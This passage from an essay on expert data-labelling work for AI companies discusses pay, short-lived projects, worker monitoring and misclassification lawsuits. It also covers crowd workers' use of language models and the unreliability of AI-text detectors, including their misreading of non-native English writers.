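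As language models got better at simple labelling, AI companies began paying for knowledge that fewer people have. Recruiters now offer lawyers up to $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025, and Nieva's *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (2026) reported that it was seeking to raise money at a $20 billion valuation.

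The start-ups that Irani studied played down their workers, but Mercor and its rivals advertise how well qualified theirs are. Their clients pay for answers written by professionals such as doctors or lawyers. The companies advertise these professionals as a group, and each one remains as anonymous to the public as a Turker.

凤凰网 describes Katya, who turned to this work after AI had taken over much of her marketing copywriting. A program called Melvin interviewed her. Before starting, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Managers said only that the work was for "the client".

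One worker liked the job and the pay. Two days after she began, the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced in the channel that it was over. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before an introductory meeting. She took it and worked until she had to sleep.

Design on Mechanical Turk was harder because workers kept leaving. In work like Katya's, the project may end before the workers leave. Turkopticon took years to build up its reviews and moderators, but Katya's colleagues had only days. They could talk to one another during that time, but only in a channel that the company ran and could close. Outside forums last longer, though a worker who discusses a project there may be breaking her contract.

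The differences in pay are also much wider than they were between Turkers. A lawyer on $400 an hour can usually go back to practising law if the recruiter treats her badly, so the recruiter has to pay close to what she would earn elsewhere. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found that the workforce also includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates who cannot find jobs. They may be just as well qualified, but they have less to go back to, so recruiters can probably offer them less. Some of the writers would have a lot to gain from a campaign for a $30 minimum, but the lawyer already earns far more than that.

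Workers' legal status is as uncertain as it was on Mechanical Turk. In lawsuits filed in California in 2024 and 2025, workers accused Scale AI and Surge AI of misclassifying them as independent contractors and underpaying them. These companies chose the projects, set the rates and supervised the results, so they look more like employers than Amazon did. They respond that workers can choose whether and when to work.

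Most of the people 凤凰网 interviewed asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. The company knows their identities and controls their next project.

### When the worker uses a language model

Another reason for silence is that many workers now use language models themselves. The 2023 estimate that up to 46 per cent of Turkers do so, which TechRepublic repeats, is based on one task in one summer, soon after chatbots became popular.

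*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West of EPFL, a Swiss university, describes a study in which Turkers were asked to shorten summaries of medical research, a task almost perfectly suited to a chatbot. The researchers collected 46 texts from 44 people. They trained a program to tell human summaries from ones ChatGPT had written for the same task, and recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had typed or pasted their text. They estimated that workers had used a language model for between 33 and 46 per cent of the summaries, or about 15 to 21 texts, depending on the level of confidence required of the program's classifications. The study showed that the practice was common on a task like this one, but it could not show how many Turkers used models in general, or for jobs such as marking objects in photographs.

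In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the prevalence of model use on a summarising task at around 30 per cent. Asking workers not to use a model and making one harder to use, for example by blocking pasting, cut this by about half. But workers who were asked not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the important keywords. Requesters who wanted to know how people write therefore had much more reason to object to model use than those who only wanted good summaries.

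Models have improved so much since 2023 that neither estimate is a guide to what workers do now. Requesters also use models far more. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, they showed annotators a model's suggestions, because in an earlier test people had accepted the model's answer in about half the cases where it disagreed with them. They concluded that people and models together did better than either alone. A Turker who decided on her own to use a model could have lost her pay.

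Companies have a legitimate interest in policing workers' use of chatbots. If a client pays for a lawyer's judgement and gets a chatbot's, the data may be worthless, and a model trained on it may learn the chatbot's mistakes. But nobody can reliably tell from a text alone whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose 1,000 people each write an answer, 300 of them with a model, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those 300 and 5 per cent of the other 700. It flags 270 people who used a model and 35 who did not. If only 100 people had used one, it would flag 90 of them and 45 who had not, so a third of its flags would be wrong.

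The detectors' mistakes would affect some workers more than others. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that several detectors often misclassified essays by non-native English speakers as machine-written, and many annotators in Kenya, India and the Philippines write in English as a second or third language. Blocking paste would also cause problems for workers who dictate their answers because typing hurts, or who draft them elsewhere in case the page crashes.

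Companies can monitor workers as well as the text, as Mercor does with its monitoring software. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints under European data protection law about Scale AI's Outlier platform. According to a summary that ChatGPT wrote, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), noyb alleges unlawful tracking of workers, intrusive biometric identity checks and failure to answer requests for personal data. Regulators have not yet ruled on the allegations. If they are true, Outlier holds far more information about its workers than any requester on Mechanical Turk did, and the workers cannot find out what that information is.

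All this makes it harder for a designer to learn how people do the job. The telephone operators whom Muller and his colleagues watched had no reason to hide their shortcuts. An annotator who has a chatbot correct her grammar may be breaking a rule, or may not know whether she is. If a researcher asks to watch her work or install a plug-in that records it, it is safer for her to refuse. Even a worker who has never used a model may say no, because a recording could be used against her if a detector flags her by mistake.
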